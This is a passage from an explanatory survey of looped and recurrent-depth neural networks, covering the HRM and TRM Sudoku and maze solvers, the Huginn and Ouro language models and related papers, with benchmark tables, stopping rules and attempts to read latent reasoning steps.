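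### Random starts, noise and restarts

HRM and TRM start every puzzle from the same latent state. Huang and colleagues drew a new random starting state each time during training, and also added a little noise at every update:

z_{k+1} = z_k + (1 − λ)(f(z_k; x) − z_k) + βε_k

The term ε_k is random noise, β sets its size (0.01), and λ sets the fraction of each update that is held back (0.05). A network trained this way is called an Equilibrium Reasoner. It can use extra computation at test time by running for more segments or by restarting from many random states. With restarts, the final answer comes from the run with the smallest average residual over its last three segments.

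| Network and test budget | Sudoku-Extreme (%) | Maze-Unique (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 16 segments | 84.8 | 44.9 |
| Random starts in training, 16 segments | 86.0 | 68.6 |
| Random starts and noise, 16 segments | 86.4 | 82.2 |
| The same, 64 segments | 93.0 | 88.9 |
| The same, 64 segments and 128 restarts | 99.8 | 93.0 |

The 99.8 percent Sudoku result and the depth of 40,000 layers come from separate experiments, although the paper's summary connects them. A single run of 1,024 segments, or 43,008 layers, solved 96.1 percent of a random sample of 2,048 test puzzles. The 99.8 percent result came from 128 much shorter runs per puzzle. However, with a budget of 64 segments and 128 restarts, the network solved only 97.9 percent of the 2,048-puzzle sample. The gap between 99.8 and 97.9 percent is far too large to be chance, so the two figures probably come from different selection rules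 or settings.

Most puzzles need far less computation than this. With the halting head switched on and a limit of 1,024 segments, runs used 59 segments on average and still solved 95.3 percent of the sample.

The maze scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Huang and colleagues found that most Maze-Hard mazes have several shortest paths, but the answer key accepts only one. Extra iterations didn't help networks trained on these mazes, so the researchers built Maze-Unique, whose mazes have no loops and therefore only one path. They also shrank the network, because a larger one solved nearly all of the new mazes and left no room for improvement. Dead-end filling, the method that the maze solver DT-Net seems to have learned, would solve every maze of this kind, so the network could have reached 93 percent without comparing routes.

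Selecting among 128 runs is a search, because it generates candidates, scores them and keeps the best. But the program around the network makes that selection, so the 99.8 percent result is little evidence about whether the network searches within a single run.

### Spurious attractors

A spurious attractor is a stable state that decodes to a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues looked for these states by running the network from 512 random states on each of 256 Sudoku puzzles and plotting where the runs ended. They describe four kinds of landscape, which differ in how much extra computation can help.

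| Attractors for the puzzle | More iterations | More restarts |
|---|---|---|
| None is correct | No help | No help |
| Correct and spurious ones coexist | Help only in the correct basin | Help most |
| One is correct, with a narrow or weak basin | Help some runs settle | Raise the chance of reaching it |
| One is correct, with a broad basin | Help reliably | Add little |

This explains why the residual can mislead. Suppose that the block is a contraction near a fixed point z*, so that each update multiplies distances by at most L, where L is below 1. Then

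‖z − z*‖ ≤ residual / (1 − L)

If L is 0.9 and the residual is 0.02, the state is within 0.2 of the fixed point. If that distance is small compared with the margin, the decoded grid is certain to match the one at z*. The margin is the gap between the two highest digit scores in the cell where that gap is smallest. This argument doesn't use the rules of Sudoku, so a small residual shows that the network has settled on a grid but not that the grid is correct.

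How useful the residual is for choosing among runs therefore depends on training. In the original TRM, choosing the run with the smallest residual could do worse than a majority vote among the runs. After training with random starts and noise, it did as well as the vote or better with the same number of restarts. This is likely because random starts make training cover more of the state space. When a run ends at a wrong answer, training adjusts the weights to correct it, so the remaining spurious attractors should be fewer and harder to reach. This training also made accuracy depend less on the starting state, which is a form of path independence.

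### The case for guessing

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested HRM on very easy puzzles, made by blanking out a single row or cell of a complete grid. HRM often found the right answer within one or two segments and then changed it to a wrong one, staying stable on only about 75 percent of these puzzles. Sometimes it failed throughout, even with only one cell missing, because nothing in its design forces it to copy the given digits.

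They blame the training data. Every training puzzle was extremely hard, so the network was trained on few nearly finished grids. Adding an easier copy of each puzzle, with some of the hidden digits filled in, eliminated these failures and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0 to 59.9 percent. So the instability comes from an easily fixed gap in training and reveals little about how HRM solves hard puzzles.

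On hard puzzles, Ren and Liu found that the error falls smoothly from segment to segment when averaged over many puzzles. On an individual puzzle, it usually falls quickly at first, stays level for many segments, and then drops abruptly to zero. They also plotted the latent states in two dimensions and found four patterns. Some runs solve the puzzle immediately, some linger around one point before jumping to the solution, some fail by wandering or oscillating, and some settle on a wrong answer.

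Ren and Liu took one puzzle on which HRM lingers and started the network from many points on the plane. States near the correct attractor reached it in one or two segments, while states near a spurious attractor stayed there for a long time or forever. The boundary between the two regions was clear. Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses, meaning that it settles at the first fixed point it reaches.

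If so, more guesses should help. Solving nine relabeled versions of each puzzle and taking a vote raised accuracy from 55.0 to 73.2 percent. Voting among ten saved copies of the network from different points in training raised it to 64.2 percent. With both kinds of voting and the easier training puzzles, accuracy reached 96.9 percent. The votes counted only runs that the halting head had stopped, so part of the gain comes from the network's prediction of whether it was right.

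However, search could also produce the sudden drops and the benefit of extra attempts. A program that tries digits and backtracks has a wrong grid until it finds the right branch, and many conventional search programs restart from random positions when stuck. The stronger evidence for guessing is that the starting point decides the outcome and that the network seems to have no reliable way of leaving a bad region.

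Ren and Liu also propose something that the network might be minimizing. For a grid ŷ, they count the repeated digits in every row, column and box:

E(ŷ) = Σ_u Σ_d max(0, count(d, u) − 1)

Here u runs over the 27 rows, columns and boxes, and d over the nine digits. A row with three 5s adds 2. Between the two attractors in their example, E rises slightly before it falls to zero, so the spurious attractor sits in a shallow local minimum. Gradient descent can get stuck in the same way, but they caution that it would be premature to say HRM runs an optimization algorithm on E. They chose E after training, whereas some other networks are designed to solve Sudoku by lowering an explicit energy. E also ignores the clues, so a legal grid for a different puzzle would score zero.

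### What the states contain

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, instead describe HRM as gradually refining a solution in a way that reflects the puzzle's constraints. They first compared the published HRM with transformers of similar size on 500 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. A plain recurrent transformer with one state solved 51.4 percent, slightly more than HRM, and a second recurrent design solved 48.4 percent. Networks without this kind of recurrence solved almost none.

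The recurrent baselines' accuracy fluctuated during training, and these figures are their best results on the test puzzles. The first baseline fell to 25.4 percent two epochs after its peak. The comparison still supports the ARC Prize finding that HRM's two-state hierarchy isn't the reason it performs well.

The two states have different roles, which depend on the task. In Sudoku, the high-level state holds the developing solution. Setting it to zero in the last segment lowered the share of correct cells by 26 percentage points, while zeroing the low-level state in any single segment lowered it by less than one point. In mazes, replacing the low-level state with one from another maze made about half of the valid paths invalid, so that state seems to hold the route until the end. Mazes also need much less refinement than Sudoku. The share of valid paths rose from 25 to 89 percent after one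 further segment and then leveled off near 93 percent.

Despite its name, the high-level state also doesn't work on the whole puzzle at once. Each update acts mostly on nearby cells, and repeated updates build the larger solution, much as in the Sokoban agent. In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) disturbed the high-level state at one cell of a maze path and measured where the change went. In HRM, 37 percent of the change stayed within one step along the path, compared with 58 percent in TRM and 3 percent by chance.

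The result of another swap by Rodrigues and Kang fits the guessing account better than their own explanation. In the fifth of 16 segments, they replaced the high-level Sudoku state with one from a different puzzle. The share of correct cells fell by 61 percentage points, even though the network kept receiving the original puzzle for the rest of the run. The maze solvers of Bansal and colleagues almost always recovered from a similar swap, so HRM evidently depends far more than they do on the state it starts from.

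The two accounts conflict less than their labels suggest. Rodrigues and Kang report smooth improvement averaged over many puzzles, and Ren and Liu had already shown that such averages hide sudden jumps. Both groups also found that the network's state usually settles when it solves a puzzle. In Rodrigues and Kang's sample, the size of an update fell from about 3.0 to 0.09 on solved puzzles, while the state tended to keep oscillating on failed ones.

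The paper's most relevant result for inner optimization is negative. A linear probe predicted with about 88 percent accuracy whether a cell broke a rule, so the states contain information about conflicts. But removing the directions the probes found hurt performance no more than removing random directions. If HRM worked by reducing a count of conflicts, we would expect removing the probes' directions to hurt more. The network may store the conflict information in another form that the probes missed, but nobody has yet shown that it uses such a count.

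### Keeping a correct answer

Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, studied how TRM loses answers it has already found. In one TRM with attention, accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme peaked at 62.2 percent after 468 layers and fell to 58.1 percent by 1,872. In the second half of that run, the model changed 21 percent of its correct cells to a wrong digit at least once. It also lost 20 percent of its early solutions within another 36 updates.

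Overthinking doesn't affect every TRM and seems to depend on the details of training. Another TRM, which Li and colleagues retrained with the published recipe, scored 73.6 percent on the standard test and 83.7 percent on a sample of puzzles when it ran for 24,960 layers.

In TRM, each new state completely replaces the old one. The new design, InfiLoop, treats the block's output z_t as a proposal and moves the state h only part of the way toward it:

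h_t = h_{t−1} + γ_t(z_t − h_{t−1})

γ_t = e_t / (βD_{t−1} + e_t), with D_t = βD_{t−1} + e_t

The weight e_t is a learned score for the proposal, D is a running total of past scores, and β reduces the influence of older scores. With β at 0.44, close to its learned value, and a score of 1 every time, γ settles at 0.56. A proposal that then scores 10 moves the state 93 percent of the way to the proposal, and one that scores 0.1 moves it 11 percent. Bear and colleagues also averaged the old state with the new one, but with a learned weight that didn't depend on the proposal.

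In the same test, InfiLoop kept every solution it found early, even after the researchers disturbed its state. In TRM, a disturbance of one part in 10,000 grew as large as the state within 12 updates.

Li and colleagues report that the complete InfiLoop system, with 7 million parameters, scores 97.9 percent on Sudoku-Extreme. In their controlled test of depth on a sample of puzzles, accuracy rose from 90.9 percent at 1,872 layers to 92.4 percent at 3,744 and 92.7 percent at 24,960. Nearly all of the gain comes well before 20,000 layers, though accuracy keeps improving past that point. Depth alone apparently doesn't account for the 97.9 percent.

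Nobody has found a separate rating component in the Sokoban agent, and the learned score is the closest thing to one in these networks. γ stayed around 0.40 while a puzzle was unsolved, jumped to 0.91 at the update that completed the grid, and then fell to 0.56. Late in a run, the median logarithm of the score was 7.25 for correct grids, 2.75 for grids with 20 wrong cells and −0.58 for grids with 33. Removing the score lowered accuracy by 6 to 7 points, so the score affects the result as well as tracking it.

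Li and colleagues built the scorer into the network, but training determined what it scores highly, without labels for which proposals were correct. The scorer may respond only to the network's confidence rather than check the rules of Sudoku. The network is usually confident in correct grids, so either kind of scorer would produce much the same pattern. Testing the scorer on spurious attractors, where the network has settled firmly on a wrong grid, would help distinguish the two.

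## Huginn, a language model trained to run its middle layers any number of times

Each of the puzzle networks learned a single task. Geiping and colleagues trained a much larger recurrent-depth network, a language model called Huginn, on ordinary text, code and mathematics. Huginn predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and users can choose how many times its middle layers repeat before each prediction. Most language models do better on hard problems when they write out their reasoning. Geiping and colleagues wanted a model that could do some of that reasoning in its latent state, without putting it into words.

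### Eight layers, four of them repeated

Huginn has two opening layers P, a recurrent block R of four layers, and two closing layers C. For a text x and K iterations, it computes

e = P(x)

z_0 = random noise

z_k = R(e, z_{k−1}), for k = 1, …, K

p = C(z_K)

where p gives a probability for every possible next token. Each token in the text has its own latent state of 5,280 numbers. The block uses attention, so a token's state also draws on the states of the tokens before it.

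Every iteration receives the vector e, which encodes the text. A learned matrix combines e with the previous state, as in the maze networks of Bansal and colleagues. The random starting state is meant to encourage path independence.

With K iterations, Huginn is 2 + 4K + 2 layers deep, which comes to 36 layers at 8 iterations, 132 at 32 and 260 at 64. It has 3.5 billion weights however many iterations it runs, and about 1.5 billion of them are in the recurrent block.

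### Training at random depths

During training, the number of iterations, K, changes from batch to batch. The program draws a number τ from a normal distribution with mean log 32 − 1/8 and standard deviation 1/2, then draws K − 1 from a Poisson distribution with mean e^τ. The average K is 33, but the distribution has a long upper tail. By this formula, fewer than 2 percent of draws are 8 or below and about 6 percent are above 64, so a test at 64 iterations is still within the training range.

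Gradients pass through only the last eight iterations, so a batch with 60 iterations needs no more memory for backpropagation than a batch with eight. The opening layers still receive a training signal because their output e enters each of those eight iterations. As in the progress training of Bansal and colleagues, the block learns to improve a state that earlier iterations have produced.

The first two full-scale training runs failed. In the first, each iteration mixed information between tokens, and repeating this made all their states nearly identical. In the second, the block learned to ignore the state it received, so the model predicted text equally well after 1 iteration and after 32. The third run used a learned injection matrix, extra rescaling inside each layer, and a much lower learning rate. It ran on 4,096 AMD graphics processors and covered about 800 billion tokens, with an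 unusually large share of code and mathematics.

### Which tasks use the iterations

The table shows Huginn's accuracy, in percent, on five multiple-choice tests. SciQ and the two ARC sets contain science questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, and MMLU covers exam questions in many subjects. Guessing would score 25 percent on each.

| Iterations | SciQ | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
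|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1 | 34.9 | 24.1 | 29.3 | 23.6 |
| 4 | 80.0 | 49.1 | 28.0 | 43.5 | 23.4 |
| 8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 35.2 | 58.5 | 25.3 |
| 16 | 93.9 | 69.5 | 37.7 | 64.7 | 31.3 |
| 32 | 93.5 | 69.9 | 38.2 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Accuracy on SciQ, which mostly tests recall of facts, is close to its peak after 8 iterations. Accuracy on MMLU is still at chance level after 8 iterations and rises only between 8 and 16. None of the five benchmarks gains a full point between 16 and 32.

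The scores at the top of the table are low partly because Huginn hardly ever trained with so few iterations. Geiping and colleagues found that between 180 billion and 800 billion tokens of training, Huginn's scores on hard tasks rose at 32 iterations but not at one. They conclude that the improvement lies entirely in the repeated use of the block, but a model that almost never trained at one iteration would probably show this pattern wherever its knowledge was stored.

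The number of iterations that improve accuracy also depends on the length of the prompt. On ARC-Challenge with no worked examples in the prompt, accuracy levels off after 8 to 12 iterations. With one example it levels off at around 20, and with 25 to 50 examples at around 32.

In *Late Entry in Looped Language Models*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) report a more recent measurement on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school math problems. They first fine-tuned Huginn on instructions, so the model they tested isn't quite the original.

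| Iterations | Layers of computation | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36 | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| 16 | 68 | 38.2 | 42.1 |
| 32 | 132 | 39.1 | 21.9 |
| 64 | 260 | 39.7 | 11.1 |

Going from 8 to 16 iterations adds 11.5 points, but going from 32 to 64 adds only 0.6, or about eight problems, and halves the speed. The maze solvers could keep improving over hundreds of iterations, while Huginn gets nearly all of its improvement by half its average training depth.

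Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn on ARC-Challenge for up to 1,024 iterations, or 4,100 layers, and accuracy stayed between 37.0 and 37.9 percent. The extra iterations didn't cause overthinking on this test, but they didn't help Huginn solve more problems either.

### What the 50-billion-parameter comparison means

Geiping and colleagues say that Huginn can keep improving until it uses as much computation as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters. An ordinary model uses each weight roughly once per token. At 32 iterations, Huginn uses the 1.5 billion weights in its repeated block 32 times, which takes as much arithmetic as using 48 billion weights once. Its other layers bring the total to about 50 billion. They estimate that training Huginn takes as much computation as training a 32-billion-parameter model. This figure is presumably lower because training doesn't compute gradients through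 most of the iterations.

The comparison covers only the amount of arithmetic, so it doesn't mean that Huginn performs like a model of that size or stores as much knowledge. The closest match in training compute is a 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model partway through its training, at 800 billion tokens. The table also includes a smaller OLMo-2 model trained on five times as much text. MATH is a set of competition problems, HumanEval is a programming test, and all figures are percentages.

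| Model | Training tokens | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, 3.5 billion | 0.8 trillion | 38.2 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 12.6 | 23.2 |
| OLMo-2, 32 billion | 0.8 trillion | 54.7 | 59.5 | 26.8 | 5.7 | 17.7 |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 4 trillion | 57.4 | 60.6 | 61.9 | 19.1 | 10.4 |

Huginn does better than the larger model on mathematics and code but much worse on tests of knowledge. The loop may explain some of this, but so may the training text, which favored mathematics and code. On a smaller test, the elementary science questions of OpenBookQA, Huginn's accuracy rose from 38.2 to 49.2 percent when the prompt supplied a relevant fact. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 gained less, which suggests that Huginn has limited memory for facts.

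Huginn is slow for its size. In a speed test with an unoptimized implementation, it produced 201 tokens per second at 32 iterations, compared with 917 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo models and 283 per processor for the 32-billion-parameter one.

To isolate the effect of the loop, Geiping and colleagues also trained a version of Huginn that runs the block only once. After both had trained on the same 180 billion tokens, Huginn solved 9.0 percent of GSM8K problems and the single-pass version solved 1.8 percent. The two models have the same number of weights, but Huginn performs 132 layers of computation and the single-pass version performs eight. The result shows that iterating is a good use of a fixed number of weights, but not whether it is a good use of a fixed amount of computation, which is the harder test. Researchers have since addressed that question with scaling laws for looped models.

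### Settling, orbits and drifts

Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn for 128 iterations, took each token's last state as its approximate end point, and measured how far each earlier state was from it. The states of most tokens converge, but at very different speeds. In a question that asks for something unsafe, the tokens in the phrase that makes it unsafe converge most slowly. Training used the same number of iterations for every token in a passage, so these differences were not built into the training setup.

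A few tokens behave differently. In a problem that begins with a three-egg omelette, the state for the token "3" moves in an orbit instead of settling. For the token "wrong" in the unsafe question, the state drifts steadily in one direction, which Geiping and colleagues call a slider. They suggest that orbits could help with arithmetic, as periodic patterns do in some ordinary transformers, and that a drift could count iterations. They based these ideas on plots of selected tokens and did not test them by changing the state.

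Such tokens are very rare. Blayney and colleagues classified the behavior of every token in the GSM8K test questions over 128 iterations. Without a system prompt (general instructions placed before the question), only about 0.02 percent of tokens failed to settle. For their plots, Geiping and colleagues had used a long system prompt describing a thoughtful assistant, which raised the share to 0.14 percent. Filler text of the same length gave 0.05 percent, so length explains only part of the effect.

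These percentages depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by looking at the trajectories. Their method also counts a token as settled if its state keeps pointing in nearly the same direction, so it would miss a small orbit. Even so, Huginn probably doesn't use orbits for most of its arithmetic, because nearly all tokens in these math problems reach a fixed point.

### Stopping one token at a time

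Tokens converge at different speeds, so Huginn can run fewer iterations on the easy ones. Without any extra training, Geiping and colleagues stop iterating on a token when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions from two successive iterations falls below 0.0005. On MMLU questions, the model stopped earliest on high school mathematics and took an average of 3.5 more iterations on moral scenarios.

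A token that stops early has no states for the later iterations, so other tokens that run longer attend to its last available state instead. On GSM8K, a version of Huginn with averaged weights scored 46.6 percent without early stopping and between 44.4 and 44.8 percent with it.

A cruder rule, stopping the model as soon as its most likely token had stayed the same for five iterations, did much worse, and accuracy fell to between 26 and 31 percent. Evidently the most likely token can still change after several stable iterations, or the state can still be improving in ways that matter for later tokens.

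Results from Jin and colleagues support the second explanation. They fine-tuned Huginn to run only eight iterations on a new token while letting that token attend to earlier tokens' states from the last eight of 32 iterations. It solved 39.6 percent of GSM8K problems, the same as with 32 iterations for every token. When every token stopped after eight, it solved 26.3 percent. In both setups with eight iterations, the new token starts from the same kind of noise and goes through the same block eight times. Much of the benefit of a long loop therefore seems to come from the states it provides for later tokens, at least after fine-tuning for this setup.

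### Small steps inside a loop

In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) looked more closely at the path a state takes. They trained their own 12-layer model, about the size of GPT-2, rather than studying Huginn. It has three separate loops, one over layer 4, one over layers 5 and 6 together, and one over layer 7.

Inside each loop, the steps shrank quickly, usually within 5 to 10 iterations. Late in training, the cosine between successive steps was about 0.5 to 0.65, so each step turned about 50 to 60 degrees from the one before. When the state passed from one loop to the next, it moved much farther than in an average step within a loop. Pappone and colleagues describe this as fine adjustment inside a loop on top of a slower, larger drift through the network. Some of the contrast comes from the averaging, because a loop that settles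 adds many tiny steps to the average.

They also propose a stopping rule based on acceleration, the change from one step to the next:

a_k = ‖(z_{k+1} − z_k) − (z_k − z_{k−1})‖

The loop ends when a_k is below a threshold twice in a row. Loosening the threshold cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds with almost no loss of quality. A rule based only on step size lost quality at loose thresholds, and the rule of Geiping and colleagues was slower because it has to decode a full set of probabilities each time.

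It's less clear that using acceleration itself causes the improvement. For two steps of equal length at the reported angles, a_k is between 0.84 and 1 times the length of a step, so a_k and step length are nearly the same measure. The requirement to pass the test twice may explain much of the improvement.

### What each layer does

When Huginn's state settles, each of the block's four layers still changes it, but every full iteration returns it to the same place. For example, the layers might take the state from A to B, C, D and back to A in every iteration. Blayney and colleagues prove that when the whole block reaches a fixed point, the state after each layer also has its own fixed point, and they observed such cycles in Huginn and several other looped models. Once the states repeat, each layer also attends to the same earlier tokens in every iteration.

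In ordinary language models, layers at different depths tend to do different jobs. Some gather information from other tokens, and the last ones refine the prediction of the next token. Blayney and colleagues asked whether a looped model repeats this whole sequence in each iteration. They measured how widely each layer spreads its attention and compared the pattern with an ordinary model's. The correlation was 0.89 for a Llama model that other researchers had converted into a loop and −0.24 for Huginn.

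They attribute Huginn's unusual pattern to the rescaling inside its layers, which prevents the very large activations that shape attention in ordinary models. Removing those activations from the converted Llama made it stop resembling the original, as this explanation predicts. The rescaling that made Huginn trainable may also have changed how it divides up its computation.

Blayney and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on Huginn's states to pick the right answers to ARC-Easy questions. Accuracy rose steeply for about ten iterations and then leveled off, much as the model's own scores did. The early iterations clearly add usable information, but this test doesn't show whether they do so through a sequence of reasoning steps or by gradually sharpening one representation.

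A further experiment tested whether settling protects a model from overthinking. It used small looped models in which a single number ρ multiplies the old state at each iteration, trained with at most 16 iterations. With ρ at 0.25, the models predicted text about equally well far beyond 16 iterations. With ρ at 1, where the old state never fades, the state kept growing and predictions got worse. This is evidence that stable dynamics let a language model run past its training depth, and it is stronger than a comparison of finished models because little else differed between the models tested.

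### Looking for hidden reasoning steps

If Huginn reasons in its latent state, researchers might be able to read the intermediate results there. This matters for oversight because latent reasoning could replace the written chain of thought that people can read, a concern Geiping and colleagues acknowledge. They respond that ordinary models also compute a great deal between their layers, and that researchers need tools for reading internal states anyway.

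Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, tried to read such steps from Huginn. They gave it arithmetic questions with three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2, and told it to answer without showing its work. They then decoded the state after every layer with the logit lens, which applies only the final conversion from states to tokens, and the coda lens, which runs the state through Huginn's closing layers first.

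The two methods often disagreed about the same state. After the fourth layer of the block, the logit lens gave unrelated words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave digits. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits, while the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". This fits the finding that each layer settles at its own point. The closing layers receive only the fourth layer's output in training, so they aren't trained to decode the other layers' outputs. A researcher who used one lens on the wrong layer could easily conclude that a state held no numbers when it did.

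For the main test, Lu and colleagues picked the layer that each lens read best and tracked how the intermediate result and the final answer ranked among likely tokens over 16 iterations. For 2 × 3 + 1, these are 6 and 7. Both rose together in the first few iterations, with the final answer ahead. If Huginn worked in steps, as a person would, the intermediate result should have risen first. Around the sixth iteration, the two briefly swapped places in most examples. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model might be reconsidering its answer in light of the intermediate result, but they did not pursue this.

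This is fairly weak evidence against hidden steps. Huginn answered only 19 percent of the questions correctly, and only 67 of 2,000 met the conditions for the test, which included a correct answer and single-digit results. With so few possible answers, Huginn may have guessed some of the 67 rather than calculated them. The block also has four layers, so it could finish a short calculation within an iteration or two, too quickly for one reading per iteration to separate the steps. Both lenses can detect an intermediate result only if the state stores it in a form that resembles a prediction of that number. Lu and colleagues concede that their tools could miss something subtler and recommend altering the states to see how the answer changes. Similar experiments showed that the Sokoban agent uses its plan.

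On GSM8K, they found that Huginn solved 3.1 percent of problems at 4 iterations and 4.9 percent at 32 when it had to answer without written working, a difference of about 24 problems. More iterations, up to 256, didn't help. When it could write out its steps, it solved 24.9 percent when the answer's format was judged strictly and 38.1 percent when it was judged more loosely. The much higher scores that Jin and colleagues report presumably also rely on written working. Iterating makes Huginn better at producing each step of a written solution, but it doesn't substitute for writing the steps out.

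## Looped language models since Huginn

Huginn was trained on less than a trillion tokens, so it left open whether a looped model could compete with ordinary models when trained on as much text. Ouro, released in October 2025, was trained on almost ten times as much as Huginn. Since then, researchers have also measured how much each iteration helps and studied why extra iterations often hurt performance.

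### Ouro

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens. The design is simpler than Huginn's. It runs the entire stack of layers four times, without input injection. The smaller model has 24 layers and the larger has 48, which gives 96 and 192 layers of computation.

Zhu and colleagues began training with eight iterations but cut the number to four after the first 3 trillion tokens because the loss kept spiking. At that point, they also made the larger model by duplicating the smaller one's layers.

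Ouro also learns when to stop. After each iteration t, a small gate gives the probability λ_t of stopping there, assuming that the model has not stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at iteration t is

p_t = λ_t · (1 − λ_1)(1 − λ_2) … (1 − λ_{t−1})

and the last iteration takes whatever probability remains. If the gate gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the four probabilities are 0.10, 0.27, 0.38 and 0.25. The user sets a threshold, and the model stops once the running total reaches it. With a threshold of 0.5, the running totals of 0.10, 0.37 and 0.75 mean that it stops after the third iteration.

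During training, the model predicts the next token after every iteration. If ℓ_t is the error at iteration t, the loss for one token is

Σ_t p_t ℓ_t − β·H(p)

where H is the entropy of the stopping probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal. Without this bonus, later iterations would make better predictions and receive more weight, which would train them further and bring them still more weight, until the model always ran to the end. In a second stage, Zhu and colleagues freeze everything except the gate and train it to continue when another iteration reduces the error by more than about 0.005.

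On MMLU, a set of exam questions also used to test Huginn, the smaller model scored about 66 percent with an average of 2.5 iterations and 67 percent with all four. At moderate compute budgets, the trained gate beat a rule that stopped when the state changed little, but by no more than one or two points.

Zhu and colleagues compared Ouro with larger ordinary models, including Alibaba's Qwen3. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and MATH500 is a sample of 500 competition problems. All scores are percentages and are for base models, before any fine-tuning for reasoning.

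| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| BBH | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| GSM8K | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| MATH500 | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |

Ouro matches models about three times its size, but it doesn't use less computation. Four passes through its 2.6 billion parameters take roughly as much arithmetic per token as one pass through 10 billion, which is more than the 8-billion-parameter model needs. The training text also differed. Ouro's later training stages included a lot of mathematics and many solved problems, which probably explains part of the large gap on MATH500.

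Two controlled experiments with much smaller networks show more clearly what looping contributes. In the first, networks memorized invented biographies and stored about 2 bits of information per parameter whether they looped or not. In the second, networks evaluated nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23 without writing out any steps. On expressions with 24 operations, a three-layer block repeated four times was right 92 percent of the time. Twelve different layers, which take the same amount of computation, were right 35 percent of the time, and the three-layer block run once was right 11 percent of the time. On expressions with 10 operations, the repeated block led the twelve layers by only 4 percentage points. Looping seems to help a network combine facts but not store more of them, which fits Huginn's good results in mathematics and poor results on tests of knowledge.

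### Running Ouro past four iterations

Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned both models to write out long solutions. They tested these reasoning versions on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level science and mathematics problems, and on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The table shows accuracy, in percent, at different numbers of iterations.

| Model and test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
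|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6B base, MMLU | 51.6 | 67.6 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| 1.4B reasoning, OlympiadBench | 2.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 72.3 | 69.5 | 66.8 |
| 2.6B reasoning, OlympiadBench | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 39.3 |
| 2.6B reasoning, AIME 2024 | 3.0 | 52.0 | 70.3 | 64.7 | 57.0 | 56.3 | 39.0 |

Past four iterations, Ouro's base model slowly gets worse at multiple-choice questions, while the larger reasoning model loses almost half of its accuracy on OlympiadBench. A written solution can require thousands of predictions, each dependent on the ones before, so small errors have more chances to accumulate than in a multiple-choice answer, which requires only one. However, Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro's replies to harmful requests became safer as iterations increased, even past four.

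### Looping the layers of an existing model

Training a looped model from scratch is expensive. McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, instead converted three ordinary models with about a billion parameters each: TinyLlama, OLMo and Llama. They rearranged the 22 layers of TinyLlama as follows:

1. Keep the first four layers as opening layers.
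2. Delete the next six.
3. Use the following eight as the recurrent block.
4. Keep the last four as closing layers.

The converted model has an added input-injection matrix like Huginn's. It has 73 percent of the original's parameters, not counting those that translate between tokens and states. At 32 iterations, it runs 4 + 8 × 32 + 4 = 264 layers.

This works because each layer of a transformer adds its output to a shared running state instead of replacing it. All the layers therefore read and write in a similar format, and the first layer of the block can use the last layer's output. Pretrained layers gave the looped model a large head start. By extrapolating from runs of 120 billion tokens, McLeish and colleagues estimated that a looped model with random starting weights would need at least 950 billion tokens to catch up with one made from Llama.

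Deleting layers does some damage, so they first trained the converted TinyLlama on 26 billion tokens of web text to restore its general language ability. They then trained it on a mixture of web text, instructions and mathematics. The restoration phase raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 32.7 to 37.7 percent. They also saved computation by starting with few iterations and gradually raising the average number.

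The converted TinyLlama, trained with an average of four iterations, solved 26.5 percent of GSM8K problems with one iteration and 51.2 percent with 32. The original model solved 45.2 percent after training on the same text. The two models scored about the same on MMLU. The looped model used more computation per token. But when McLeish and colleagues trained both kinds of model on mathematical text and plotted accuracy against training compute, the looped models kept improving after the ordinary ones leveled off.

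The converted model still worked well at eight times its average training depth, while Ouro did not. Unlike Ouro, it was trained at random depths and uses input injection, and either difference could explain the result. The larger goal is a model that can solve harder problems than it saw in training by running deeper, which McLeish and colleagues describe as unsolved.

### A formula for diminishing returns

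Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, measured how quickly the benefit of iterating runs out. They trained looped models with 140 and 370 million parameters at average depths of 2 to 12, then ran each one for up to 24 iterations. The loss after T iterations closely followed

L(T) = L∞ + Z·e^(−zT)

where L∞ is a floor that no number of iterations can get below, Z sets how much loss iterating can remove, and z sets how quickly it does so.

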